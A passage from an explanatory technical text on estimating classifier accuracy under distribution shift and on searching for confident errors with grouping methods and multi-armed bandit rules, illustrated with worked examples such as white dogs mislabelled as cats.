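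In tests by Garg and colleagues, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method works when a shift lowers confidence along with accuracy. But it counts every prediction with a score above the threshold as correct. If 100 of 1,000 new photographs show white dogs that the model labels "cat" with 88% confidence, the method counts all 100 as correct.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods on 29 shifted collections, using 1,444 trained models. They asked whether each method ranked the models in the right order of accuracy, with 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for no relation and −1 for a reversed one. The results for average thresholded confidence varied widely:

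| New data | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Photographs with new backgrounds | 0.97 |
| Small photographs with artificial corruptions | 0.95 |
| Blond men, in a test for blond hair | 0.39 |
| Waterbirds photographed against land | 0.22 |
| Chest X-rays of women who are ill | 0.05 |

The blond men are a real example of the problem illustrated by the white dog. Most blond people in the training photographs were women, and the models tended to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. Yu and colleagues suggest that this overconfidence explains the poor results on subgroups. Other methods were no safer. One that compares average confidence on the old and new data scored 0.83 on the waterbirds but −0.75 on the X-rays, and a developer without labels couldn't know which to expect. The test was hard because these three collections contained only the subgroup on which models do worst.

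Newer methods use other information. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, argue that estimates based only on a model's own outputs inherit its biases, and use a large pretrained model as a second opinion. This improved the estimates on a range of datasets, but the second model can be wrong on the same inputs as the first. For radar detectors, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports a method whose estimates were mostly within 0.1 of the true error rate. That is accurate enough to detect a collapse in performance, but it could easily miss an extra 2% of confident errors.

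### Two worlds with the same data

No improvement in these methods can remove the need for assumptions about the shift. Garg and colleagues proved that, without such assumptions, unlabelled data cannot determine a model's accuracy on new cases, even for someone who knows the training distribution perfectly and has unlimited unlabelled data.

The mathematics course from the previous section illustrates the proof. Suppose the model predicts that all 1,000 new students will pass. In World A, most of the students with little video time are well prepared, as in earlier years. In World B, most of them are struggling. The click records and the model's outputs are the same in both worlds.

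| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Students with little video time, predicted to pass at 88% | 300 | 300 |
| Number of these who pass | 264 | 138 |
| Other students, predicted to pass at 90% | 700 | 700 |
| Number of these who pass | 630 | 630 |
| Accuracy of the model | 89.4% | 76.8% |

Any method that uses only last year's labelled records, this year's unlabelled records and the model's outputs must give the same estimate in both worlds. If the estimate is right in World A, it is 12.6 percentage points too high in World B. The best compromise, 83.1%, is wrong by 6.3 points in both. Adding more unlabelled records doesn't help, because they would also be the same in both worlds.

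The accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on new data can be determined if and only if the available information and assumptions leave just one possible P(y | x) for that data. The accuracy can then be calculated from it. If more than one remains, they give different label probabilities for some inputs, so the accuracy of at least one classifier depends on which is correct. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard in general as finding the best possible classifier, because both require P(y | x).

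### What assumptions make possible

A suitable assumption can rule out one of the worlds. The most common assumption, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), is that P(y | x) has not changed. Developers can then reweight the old labelled cases to match the new data, so that a type of case that has become twice as common counts twice as much. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), the old data must also cover every type of case in the new data. The assumption is false in World B, and the old data contain no labelled white dogs to reweight.

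Different assumptions can lead to different answers from the same data. Garg and colleagues prove this for two overlapping bell curves, but an invented example is simpler. A model diagnoses flu in every patient with a fever and in nobody else. In the training data, half the patients had flu. Fever occurred in 90% of those with flu and 20% of the others, so the model was wrong about 15% of patients. Among new patients, 76% have a fever.

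- If the chance of flu given a fever, or given no fever, is the same as before, the error rate has risen to about 16.5%.
- If flu has become more common but causes fever as often as before, 80% of the new patients have flu and the error rate has fallen to 12%.

The unlabelled data fit both explanations, so they cannot show whether the model has become worse or better.

Some methods give a cautious bound instead of a single estimate. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on the old data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. Their bound is

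error on new data ≤ error on old data + (disagreement on new data − disagreement on old data) + an allowance for sampling

where disagreement counts only in regions that the old and new data do not share. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a suitable critic would give the face three times as much weight as the coat. It would agree with the model on every training photograph and disagree on every white dog. If white dogs made up 10% of the new photographs, the bound would allow for an error rate of at least 10%.

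The bound depends on three assumptions. The same rule must determine the true labels in the old and new data. Where the two overlap, the model must not be wrong more often on the new cases. Elsewhere, the extra disagreement between the model and the true labels must not exceed what the critic found.

Mishra and Liu tested the bound on ten image collections and one of online comments. It held in 93% or 99% of cases, depending on which layer of the network the critic used. These figures exclude models trained to blur the difference between old and new data, for which the bound was less reliable. Average thresholded confidence overstated accuracy in 71% of cases, and average confidence in 90%. Neither is meant as a bound, but an unbiased estimate would overstate accuracy only about half the time. The bound was less precise, differing from the true accuracy by an average of 12 or 25 percentage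 points, compared with 7 for average thresholded confidence.

A critic can therefore indicate that the training data don't determine how to label white dogs, but it can't show that the model labels them wrongly, because the training data support the critic's labels no better than the model's.

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* avoids assumptions about the shift by using a small labelled sample of new cases. The method uses part of the sample to train an audit model, which predicts whether the original model's label is right. It uses the rest to build prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels that contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The lists tend to be longer for cases where the audit model gives the original label a lower chance of being right.

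The basic guarantee is again an average. In the paper's example, a model has memorised the 90% of the population it saw in training, and its lists could reach the 90% target by including the true label for all of those cases and none of the others. A second version of the method gives separate guarantees for cases the audit model rates as reliable and cases it rates as unreliable, but these are only as useful as the ratings. If the labelled sample contains no white dogs, the audit model may well rate them as reliable.

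### What random labels cost

The simplest way to get labels is to draw confident predictions at random and have the oracle check them. This gives an unbiased estimate of their error rate without assuming anything about the shift, but it finds errors slowly. If a share e of the confident predictions is wrong, finding the first error takes 1/e labels on average, which is 20 labels at an error rate of 5%, 100 at 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%.

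By the usual 95% standard, finding no errors in a random sample of 300 labelled predictions still allows an error rate of about 1%. At that rate, the chance of finding none is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Among a million confident predictions, a 1% error rate would mean 10,000 errors, possibly all of the same kind.

The hate-speech filter studied by Attenberg and colleagues shows how expensive random labelling can become. They put the share of hateful pages on the web at less than 0.1%, and consider a classifier with what the paper calls a "95% error rate" on each class. This is a slip for 95% accuracy, as their other figures show. At a prevalence of exactly 0.1%, a random sample of 20,000 pages contains:

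- 20 hateful pages, of which the classifier misses 5%, or one page
- 19,980 harmless pages, of which it flags 5%, or 999 pages.

Someone looking for hate speech that the filter missed can skip the pages it flagged, but that leaves 18,982 pages labelled "harmless", and only one of those labels is wrong. Reading them all at 30 seconds a page would take about 158 hours. The missed page might not have a high confidence score, and Attenberg and colleagues note that reliable labels often require more than one reader per page. Yet the filter would let through 50,000 hateful pages in every billion it processed.

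A searcher who knows where to look has to read far fewer pages. Attenberg and colleagues mention one rare kind of hate speech, directed at people with dwarfism. If the missed page were of this kind, and pages about dwarfism made up 0.1% of those labelled "harmless", the searcher would have to read only about 19 pages to find it.

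## Dividing the unlabelled cases into groups

The searcher in the hate-speech example knew which rare topic to read about. Usually nobody knows that in advance, so the searcher has to divide the cases into groups before seeing any labels. *Discovering Blind Spots of Predictive Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), an early version of the paper that introduced the white-dog example, presents the first algorithm for doing this. It defines the search as a formal problem and solves it in two steps. The first step forms the groups, and the second uses a rule to choose which group to label next.

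### The search problem

The search set X consists of the N cases to which the black-box model gives the critical class c with a confidence above the threshold. For any case x, the oracle returns the true label o(x) and the cost of labelling it, a number from 0 to 1. Each label then has a utility of

u(x) = 1[o(x) ≠ c] − γ × cost(x)

where the first term is 1 if the model's label is wrong and 0 if it is right, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the cost matters. With a label budget of B, the task is to pick B cases from X, one after another, so that their total utility is as high as possible.

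In their experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues set the threshold at 0.65, γ at 0.2 and B at 20% of the search set. Every photograph cost 1 to label, so a searcher who labelled 100 photographs and found 30 errors would score 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 10. The 20 subtracted would be the same for any 100 photographs, so the task for images was to find as many errors as possible. For text, the cost rose with length, from 0 for the shortest text to 1 for the longest, but the searcher learned a text's cost only after the oracle had read it.

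This formula gives the tenth white dog the same value as the first, which later researchers changed. The confidence threshold of 0.65 is also low. With two classes, the confidence in the chosen label is always at least 0.5, and Maurer and Bennette (2018) point out in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* that even a calibrated model would be wrong on 35% of the cases exactly at the threshold.

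### Two assumptions

The method assumes that confident errors cluster in certain parts of the feature space, and that the available features can describe those parts even though the model failed to use them properly. Both assumptions hold for white dogs, since they look alike and their faces are visible in the photographs. The features need not be the model's own, which the searcher may never see.

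Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a search set contains ten photographs, two of them misclassified by the model, and any two are equally likely to be the errors. When the searcher finds one error, the other is equally likely to be any of the photographs not yet labelled, regardless of how they look. Finding both takes 7.3 labels on average, whatever order the searcher labels them in. Now suppose that the ten photographs form five pairs of lookalikes and that the two errors are always one of these pairs. The searcher can label one photograph from each pair until an error turns up, then label its partner, which takes four labels on average.

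The general result is the "no free lunch" theorem for search. In its standard form, *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) states that any two methods that never examine the same point twice do equally well on average over all possible functions, so none does better than random search. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* describes a sharper version, in which all such methods tie on a set of equally likely functions if and only if shuffling a function's values among the points always gives another function in the set. This condition holds when two errors can fall anywhere among ten photographs, but not when the two misclassified photographs must look alike, because shuffling could separate the errors.

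According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), a method that beats random search on some functions loses as much on others, so anyone who recommends it has to argue that the real problem is of the favourable kind. A common objection is that most of the functions in the theorem's average are unnatural and would never arise in a real problem. That is a fair reason not to give up on guided search, but its assumptions still need justifying. For confident errors, the argument is that they often have a systematic cause. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) extends this argument to language models, describing their individual errors as often representative of a wider pattern. The searcher has to label cases to find out whether a particular model's errors cluster.

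### From patterns to groups

Lakkaraju and colleagues' grouping method, Descriptive Space Partitioning, aims to put two cases in the same group if the model probably treats them the same way. Nobody can look inside the model, so the method uses similar features and similar confidence scores as evidence of this. If the model is wrong about one such case, it is likely to be wrong about the other.

The method first lists candidate patterns, using a standard algorithm for mining frequent patterns such as Apriori. A pattern is a combination of feature values, such as "light coat and dog's face", and covers every case in the search set that has all of them. Apriori finds the single feature values that occur often enough, then joins them into longer combinations, dropping any that are too rare. It doesn't need to check longer versions of a rare combination, because adding a condition never makes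 a pattern more common.

Each pattern q then receives a weight, and a low weight marks a good group. The weight combines five quantities:

| Quantity | What it adds up | Effect on the weight |
|---|---|---|
| g₁ | Distance of each covered case from the average features of the pattern's cases | Raises it |
| g₂ | Distance of each covered case from the average features of every other pattern | Lowers it |
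| g₃ | Distance of each covered case's confidence from the pattern's average confidence | Raises it |
| g₄ | Distance of each covered case's confidence from the average confidence of every other pattern | Lowers it |
| g₅ | Number of feature values in the pattern | Raises it |

The formula is

w(q) = λ₁g₁ − λ₂g₂ + λ₃g₃ − λ₄g₄ + λ₅g₅

where the λs set the importance of each quantity. The first four favour groups that are uniform inside and different from one another. The fifth favours short descriptions, which a developer can read. In the image data, Lakkaraju and colleagues looked at the patterns behind three of the groups and recognised white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs.

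The last step is to choose a set of patterns that together cover every case in the search set and have the lowest possible total weight. This is the weighted set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance exactly in a reasonable time. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use a greedy rule that repeatedly takes the pattern covering the most new cases per unit of weight, until every case is covered. A case covered by several chosen patterns goes to the group whose average is closest to it.

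### One greedy step

Suppose the search set for the earlier cat-and-dog classifier contains ten photographs labelled "cat". Six show light cats, with a confidence of 98%, and four show white dogs, with a confidence of 88%. All ten have a coat value of +1, while the face value is +1 for the cats and −1 for the dogs. There are three candidate patterns. At first, λ₁, λ₃ and λ₅ are 1 and the two subtracted terms are left out.

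| Pattern | Cases covered | g₁ | g₃ | g₅ | Weight | New cases per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light coat | 10 | 9.6 | 0.48 | 1 | 11.08 | 0.9 |
| Cat's face | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Dog's face | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

"Light coat" has a high weight because it contains both cats and dogs. The average face value of its ten cases is 0.2, so each of the six cats is 0.8 from the average and each of the four dogs is 1.2 from it. These distances add up to 6 × 0.8 + 4 × 1.2 = 9.6. The greedy rule therefore takes "cat's face" first, which leaves four photographs. "Light coat" would cover 4 / 11.08 = 0.36 of these per unit of weight, and "dog's face" would cover 4, so the rule takes "dog's face" and stops. All four errors are now in one group, before the oracle has labelled any photographs.

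### The guarantee and its missing condition

The greedy rule does not always find the best cover, but there is a limit to how far off it can be. Young (2008), in *Greedy Set-Cover Algorithms*, gives a short proof. Divide the weight of each pattern the rule takes equally among the cases that it newly covers, as a charge. Now consider any pattern in the best possible cover, with weight w and k cases. When the rule is about to cover the first of these cases, it could take this very pattern at a price of w/k per case, so it charges that case no more than w/k. When only i of the cases remain, the price would be at most w/i. The charges to all k cases therefore add up to at most

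w × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)

and adding up over all the patterns in the best cover gives the limit for the whole. The sum in brackets is roughly ln k, which is never more than ln N. For patterns of up to 100 cases it is 5.2, so the greedy total could in principle be about five times the best one. Young notes that, under widely held assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee much better.

Lakkaraju and colleagues claim this guarantee for their method, but their formula can produce negative weights, which the guarantee does not cover. Young's statement requires weights of zero or more, and Chvatal's *A Greedy Heuristic for the Set-Covering Problem*, which extended the guarantee from equal to unequal weights, assumed positive ones. Descriptive Space Partitioning subtracts two of the five terms in its weight formula. If all five λs are 1 in the example, the weights become −9.92 for "light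 coat", −16.64 for "cat's face" and −12.44 for "dog's face". Among patterns with the same negative weight, the greedy rule prefers the one that covers the fewest new cases, because dividing a smaller number by a negative weight gives a result closer to zero. A pattern that covers no new cases scores zero and would be chosen over all three.

Small values of λ₂ and λ₄ can prevent this. With both at 0.05, all three weights in the example are positive. But g₂ and g₄ add up distances to every other candidate pattern, and real data can easily produce hundreds of candidates, so even small values may not be enough. Lakkaraju and colleagues adjusted the λs one at a time, on 5% of the cases, to minimise the total weight. For any given set of patterns, larger values of λ₂ and λ₄ lower the total, so this procedure tends to produce negative weights unless something else limits the values.

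The restriction to positive weights is not easy to remove. An exercise in the textbook chapter *Greedy Set Cover* suggests that it is not serious, because one could first take all the patterns with negative weights, which only lower the total, and then cover the remaining cases greedily. This works if the second stage finds the exact optimum, but it does not preserve an approximate guarantee. Suppose the negative weights add up to −10, the best cover of the remaining cases has weight 10, and the greedy cover has weight 20. The best total is then 0 and the greedy total is 10, which is not within any constant factor of the best.

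Losing the guarantee matters less than it might seem, because even a valid one would cover only the total weight of the patterns. A low total weight is useful only if the errors end up grouped together, and only experiments can show whether they do.

### The four test datasets

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four collections, in which they created the mismatch themselves:

| Collection | Training data | Cases searched | Critical class |
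|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentiment | Half of 10,000 sentences from film reviews, with some groups of negative sentences removed | The other half | "Positive" |
| Subjectivity | Half of 10,000 subjective and objective sentences about films, with groups removed in the same way | The other half | "Objective" |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews of electronics | Reviews of books | "Positive" |
| Cats and dogs | From half of 25,000 photographs, only the black dogs and the cats that were not black | The other half | "Cat" |

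The features were words for texts and small image regions for photographs, with each region marked as present or absent and taken from an early layer of a pretrained neural network. The main results are for decision trees, but Lakkaraju and colleagues also ran the full search on four other types of model, including random forests and neural networks.

Bansal and Weld rebuilt the collections for their own study because the original code and data had not been released. To bias the two sets of film sentences, they trained a decision tree, randomly picked one of the leaves with mostly negative cases, and deleted every training sentence in it. The sentences in a leaf share the same answers to a series of questions, such as whether a certain word occurs. The missing group therefore always had a description in terms of feature values, which is what Descriptive Space Partitioning looks for. If the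 original groups were similar, those two collections favoured the method. The Amazon reviews are a more natural test, because nobody designed the difference between books and electronics.

The rebuilt set of photographs differs more from the original. Bansal and Weld paid online workers to rate how black each animal was from 1 to 5, and removed the cats rated 5 from the training data. They also made "dog" the critical class, so the errors they planted were black cats labelled "dog" rather than white dogs labelled "cat".

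Only some of the four collections are good tests of highly confident errors. Maurer and Bennette compared confidence with accuracy in the rebuilt versions. For both sets of film sentences, the models were most overconfident at scores not far above the threshold of 0.65. For the book reviews and the photographs, they were most overconfident at higher scores, where a person checking doubtful predictions would be less likely to look.

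### Are the errors in a few groups?

Grouping helps only if some groups contain many more errors than others. To measure this, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the true labels, which the search itself could not see, to count the errors in each group, and calculated the entropy of the distribution:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of all the errors that fall in group i. Suppose there are 40 errors and four groups. If each group has ten errors, every share is 1/4 and the entropy is 2 bits, the highest value possible with four groups. If the groups have 31, 3, 3 and 3 errors, it is about 1.13 bits. If one group has all 40, it is 0.

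Descriptive Space Partitioning was compared with three versions of k-means, a standard clustering method that repeatedly assigns each case to the nearest of k centres and then moves each centre to the average of its cases. One version used only the features, another used only the confidence scores, and the third grouped the cases by confidence and then divided those groups by features. Descriptive Space Partitioning had the lowest entropy on all four collections. The two versions of k-means that used only one kind of information did much worse than it, which supports using features and confidence together.

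But entropy has two weaknesses as a measure. Its highest possible value is log₂ of the number of groups, so a method that makes fewer groups tends to get a lower entropy, and Lakkaraju and colleagues don't report how many groups each method made. Entropy also doesn't account for group size. In the example with 31, 3, 3 and 3 errors, suppose the search set has 1,000 cases, with 775 in the first group and 75 in each of the others. The entropy is still 1.13 bits, but the error rate is 4% in every group, so the groups don't help a searcher find errors.

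A fairer test is to shuffle the cases at random among the groups, keeping each group the same size, and measure how much the entropy rises. In the example with 1,000 cases, it would hardly change, which would show that the groups are useless. A large rise would mean that the errors were concentrated in some of the original groups.

Even a large reduction in entropy may help little if there are many groups. With four groups of equal size, 29, 4, 4 and 3 errors would give an entropy 36% below that of an even spread, and most of the errors would be in one group. With 64 groups, the same 36% reduction would give an entropy of about 3.8 bits instead of 6. An even spread over about 14 groups has the same entropy, so the searcher could still have many groups to search.

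The comparison with k-means also comes from a single team. Bansal and Weld grouped their cases with the two-stage version of k-means, and Maurer and Bennette did not group theirs, so neither study repeated the comparison.

### Where grouping breaks down

The most basic failure occurs when the features don't capture the cause of the errors. If struggling and well-prepared students clicked in the same way, no grouping of the click records described earlier would separate them. The same is true of the undiagnosed cancer patients in the example from Zhang and colleagues. Sometimes the features contain the information, but the measure of distance obscures it. Bansal and Weld compared photographs by their raw pixels, and by that measure a white dog on a sofa may be closer to a white cat on the same sofa than to a white dog on a lawn. They suggest combining several ways of describing and clustering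 the cases.

Errors can also be isolated. A model may mislabel one blurred photograph, one that shows two animals and one that is badly cropped, and finding any of these errors would not help to find the others. The same is true of the errors that a well-calibrated model makes among cases that look alike. If it mislabels 5% of these cases for no reason visible in the features, every group will have an error rate of around 5%, and searching by group will work no better than picking cases at random.

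Even when the errors cluster, the groups may be the wrong size. Suppose the search set has 1,000 cases and the budget is 200 labels, the proportion that Lakkaraju and colleagues used. If the method produces 200 groups of five, labelling one case from each uses up the whole budget, and the searcher can't act on the results. Large groups can hide errors. If 20 white dogs share a group with 200 white cats, the model is wrong on only 9% of the group, and there is a 62% chance that the first five cases labelled will reveal no errors. The searcher would then probably turn to other groups. A blind spot that is too rare for the frequent-pattern algorithm doesn't get its own pattern, so its cases always end up in a mixed group.

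Choosing the number of groups by how tightly the cases cluster, as Bansal and Weld did, doesn't solve this because it ignores the budget. A richer description of the cases doesn't necessarily help either. *FailureAtlas* (2025), which is about image generators, notes that groups formed from a neural network's internal descriptions often lack a coherent meaning, because those descriptions mix several attributes together. The images in a group may share a background, a pose and a colour when only one of these is connected to the errors.

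Lakkaraju and colleagues fix the groups before the oracle gives its first label, and they name revising them during the search as a task for future work. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* changes the starting point instead, replacing frequent patterns with decision rules that approximate how the model arrives at its confident predictions. Maurer and Bennette drop the groups and fit a logistic regression to the labels collected so far. It estimates the chance that the model is wrong about a case as

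1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = β₀ × confidence + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the features of the case, and they refit the βs after every label. Until the oracle has found at least one error and one correct label, they use 1 minus the confidence as the estimate. Each label now affects the estimates for all the other cases, so no label is wasted on a group of five. But z can only rise or fall steadily with each feature. If a model were wrong about reviews of medium length and right about short and long ones, a regression on length could not represent that, while a group of medium-length reviews would capture it easily.

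## Choosing which group to label next

Once the cases are in groups, the searcher has to decide which group to label from next. A group that has already produced errors looks promising, but one or two labels can be misleading, and a better group may have had too few cases labeled to reveal its errors. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each machine is an arm, and playing it once is a pull.

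Lakkaraju and colleagues treat each group as an arm. To pull it, the searcher draws an unlabelled case at random from the group and asks the oracle for its label. The reward is the utility defined in the previous section. The examples below leave out the cost of labels, so the reward is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction.

### A bonus for uncertainty

The simplest rule is to go to the group with the highest average payoff so far. But if the first case drawn from a group of white dogs happens to be a stray white cat, which the model labelled correctly, a searcher following this rule may never go back. The usual remedy is the upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, which Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, describe as the average payoff plus a "padding function". The searcher takes one label from every group, then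 always picks the group with the highest score:

score = average payoff + √(2 ln T / n)

Here n is the number of labels taken from the group and T is the number taken from all groups. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as a group receives labels and slowly grows while the searcher labels other groups, so the searcher eventually returns to every group. Suppose the searcher has taken ten labels in all. A group with three errors in five labels scores 0.6 + 0.96 = 1.56. A group with no errors in one label scores 0 + 2.15 = 2.15, so it gets the next label.

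### Payoffs that change as cases are used up

UCB assumes that each arm pays out at a constant rate. In a search for errors, nobody needs to label the same case twice, so each draw removes a case and changes the make-up of what is left. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) uses the general formula. If a group of N cases had an error rate of p at the start, then after n draws

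error rate among the remaining cases = (N × p − errors found) / (N − n)

A group of ten cases with nine errors starts with an error rate of 90%. If the first six cases drawn are all errors, three of the remaining four are errors, so the rate among them is 75%. If the first nine are all errors, the model must be right on the last case, but the group's average payoff from the cases already drawn is still 1.

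Some versions of UCB handle changing rates by forgetting old results. In each round, discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every past result by a constant below 1, while sliding-window UCB uses only the most recent results. Garivier and Moulines analysed both for rates that change abruptly at unknown times, such as the popularity of news stories on a website. Choosing how fast to forget is difficult. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) notes that a short window discards useful information and a long one keeps misleading information, and shows that no window length achieves the best possible long-run performance, even when the rates change at most once.

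Discounting results by their age suits a search for errors particularly badly, because a group's error rate changes only when someone draws from it. With a constant of 0.5, a result that is ten rounds old has a weight of about 0.001, even if nobody has drawn from the group since. The group's bonus then becomes very large, and the searcher has to use a label to relearn an error rate that has not changed. Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020), in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, call arms "restless" if they change with time and "rested" if they change only when pulled. They cite earlier work showing that leading methods for restless arms do poorly on rested arms with falling payoffs.

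### The discount in the Bandit for Unknown Unknowns

Lakkaraju and colleagues' own rule, the Bandit for Unknown Unknowns, gives each old label this weight:

weight = cases left in the group now / cases left in the group just after that label was taken

Suppose a searcher draws cases to label from a group of ten. The second draw leaves eight cases, and the sixth leaves four. After the sixth draw, the label from the second has a weight of 4/8 = 0.5. If the searcher had stopped drawing from the group after the second draw, that label's weight would still be 1, however many labels other groups had received.

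This follows the equation in the paper. The sentence introducing the equation inverts the ratio, which would make old labels count for more than new ones. That must be a mistake, since the paper also describes the ratio as a discount.

The weights then replace the plain counts in the UCB score. The average payoff becomes a weighted average, n becomes the sum of the weights in the group, and T becomes the sum of the weights in all groups. Unlike discounted UCB, the rule has no constant for the searcher to set.

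### A search with 16 labels

Suppose a model has confidently labelled 80 photographs "cat", and the searcher has sorted them into three groups:

| Group | Photographs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly white dogs | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Mostly light cats | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Mixed brown animals | 30 | 20 | 67% |

With a budget of 16 labels, choosing photographs at random would find about 6 errors (16 × 31/80). A searcher who knew the error rates could label all ten photographs in the first group and six in the third, and find about 9 + 4 = 13. Taking turns among the groups would find between 8 and 9, because the small group with the highest error rate would get far more labels than it would under random choice.

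The bandit has no access to the rates. The table shows one possible run, with invented outcomes that roughly match those rates. The first three labels, one from each group, show an error on a white dog, a correct prediction on a light cat and an error on a brown animal. The table gives the scores as they stood just before each label was added.

| Label | White dogs | Light cats | Brown animals | Group chosen | Model's label |
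|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.48 | 1.48 | 2.48 | White dogs (tie) | Wrong |
| 5 | 2.20 | 1.65 | 2.65 | Brown animals | Right |
| 6 | 2.29 | 1.78 | 1.76 | White dogs | Wrong |
| 7 | 2.14 | 1.86 | 1.82 | White dogs | Wrong |
| 8 | 2.06 | 1.91 | 1.86 | White dogs | Wrong |
| 9 | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.88 | White dogs | Wrong |
| 10 | 1.99 | 1.97 | 1.90 | White dogs | Wrong |
| 11 | 1.99 | 1.97 | 1.90 | White dogs | Right |
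| 12 | 1.74 | 1.94 | 1.88 | Light cats | Right |
| 13 | 1.78 | 1.43 | 1.93 | Brown animals | Wrong |
| 14 | 1.81 | 1.47 | 1.88 | Brown animals | Wrong |
| 15 | 1.83 | 1.51 | 1.84 | Brown animals | Right |
| 16 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 1.59 | White dogs | Wrong |

The score for the brown animals before label 6 shows how the discount works. The group's first label was an error and its second was a correct prediction. The first label now has a weight of 28/29 = 0.97, because 29 cases were left when it was taken and 28 are left now. The weighted average is 0.97/1.97 = 0.49. The weights in all three groups add up to 4.85, so the bonus is √(2 ln 4.85 / 1.97) = 1.27, and the score is 1.76.

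This run finds 11 errors, eight among the white dogs and three among the brown animals. It uses only two labels on the light cats, which make up half of the photographs. The discount contributed little to this result. With the same draws in each group, ordinary UCB turns to the light cats sooner, at label 9, but ends with the same 16 labels and the same 11 errors.

### How well the discount fits

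Label 11 shows a weakness in the discount. Before it, the white-dog group had three photographs left, two of them errors. The draw removed the only correct prediction, so the error rate among the remaining photographs rose from 67% to 100%, but the group's weighted average fell from 1 to 0.73.

The discount gives recent labels more weight, but when cases are drawn at random, their order gives no information about the cases that remain. If the correct prediction had been the first of the eight draws instead of the last, the weighted average would have been 0.94 instead of 0.73, although the same two photographs would have been left. The error rate among the remaining photographs also stays the same on average. The first draw from this group lowers it to 8/9 with a probability of 0.9 and raises it to 1 with a probability of 0.1, so the expected rate is still 0.9.

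If the searcher initially considers every possible number of errors in a group equally likely, the chance that the next case is an error is (errors found + 1) / (labels taken + 2), whatever the order of the labels or the size of the group. After seven errors in eight labels, that chance is 80%, and it needs no discount.

The discount also affects the bonus. For a group of ten, the weights' total reaches almost 4 after six or seven labels, then falls to 2.8 after nine, so the bonus rises again as the group runs out. This tends to keep the searcher in a group until every case is labeled, which helps if the group has many errors. It may be one reason the rule did well in tests. The usual bonus, by contrast, shrinks too slowly for a finite group. *Scalable Discrete Sampling as a Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2015) points out that when cases are drawn without replacement, the estimate of the group's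 average becomes precise faster than standard bounds allow, and uses a bound that reaches zero once every case has been drawn.

Seznec and colleagues proposed another rule, RAW-UCB, which calculates a group's score from its last label, its last two, its last three and so on, and uses the lowest result. They proved that the same rule is close to optimal whether the arms are rested or restless. However, the proof requires that payoffs never rise, and a group's error rate rises whenever the searcher removes a correct prediction.

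### How the bandit did in tests

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested their rule on the four collections described in the previous section, mainly with decision trees and with a budget of 20% of the search set. The results for the new bandit are averages over 100 runs.

They measured cumulative regret, which is how much less total payoff the tested rule earns than a searcher who always picks the group with the highest expected payoff. In the example above, that searcher finds about 13 errors and the bandit found 11, so the bandit's regret is about 2. Random labelling would have a regret of about 7.

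The first comparison tested the new bandit against other rules for choosing among the same groups. The other rules were to choose at random, choose the best group so far, choose the best group so far but occasionally a random one, or use one of several kinds of UCB. These included ordinary UCB, a version for slowly changing payoffs, sliding-window UCB, and discounted UCB with constants of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The new bandit had the lowest regret on the photographs and both sets of film sentences. On the Amazon reviews, discounted UCB with a constant of 0.5 had slightly lower regret, but its performance depended heavily on the constant.

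That exception is hard to interpret. According to the formula, a constant of 0.5 makes the bonus for a neglected group grow so fast that, with more than a handful of groups, the rule selects them almost in rotation, regardless of the labels. If it behaved that way, steering towards the groups with the most errors gained nothing on the book reviews. The groups did differ, since the entropy of the errors was 32% to 37% lower than in randomly shuffled groups of the same sizes on all four collections. But a reduction of that size can still leave the errors spread over many groups, as the previous section explained.

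The second comparison tested the whole method, including grouping, against four simpler ways of choosing cases: at random, by lowest confidence, by greatest average distance from all training cases, and by greatest distance from the nearest training case. The full method had the lowest regret on every collection, even though the two distance-based methods used training data that was unavailable to it. Lakkaraju and colleagues also tried other types of model, using logistic regression on the photographs, random forests on the subjectivity sentences, support vector machines on the sentiment sentences, and a neural network on the Amazon reviews.

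They also tracked how the search sampled three groups of photographs. It often chose white chihuahuas early on, then stopped because none were left. It kept sampling the brown dogs, which were also missing from the training data, and used fewer labels on the white cats, most of which the model had labelled correctly. The method was designed to search this way, although the planted bias was simple and the features could describe it.

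### What regret leaves out

A search can have low regret and still find few errors. If every group has an error rate of 5%, all choices are equally good, so every rule, even random choice, has zero expected regret.

Regret also counts an error at a confidence of 0.66 as much as one at 0.99. With a threshold as low as 0.65, a rule could do well just by finding groups of fairly doubtful predictions. Later retests of the bandit took this into account.

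For the three text collections, the reward also depended on text length. Reading the shortest text instead of the longest increased the reward by a fifth of the amount given for finding an error, so part of any difference in regret could come from choosing groups of short texts.

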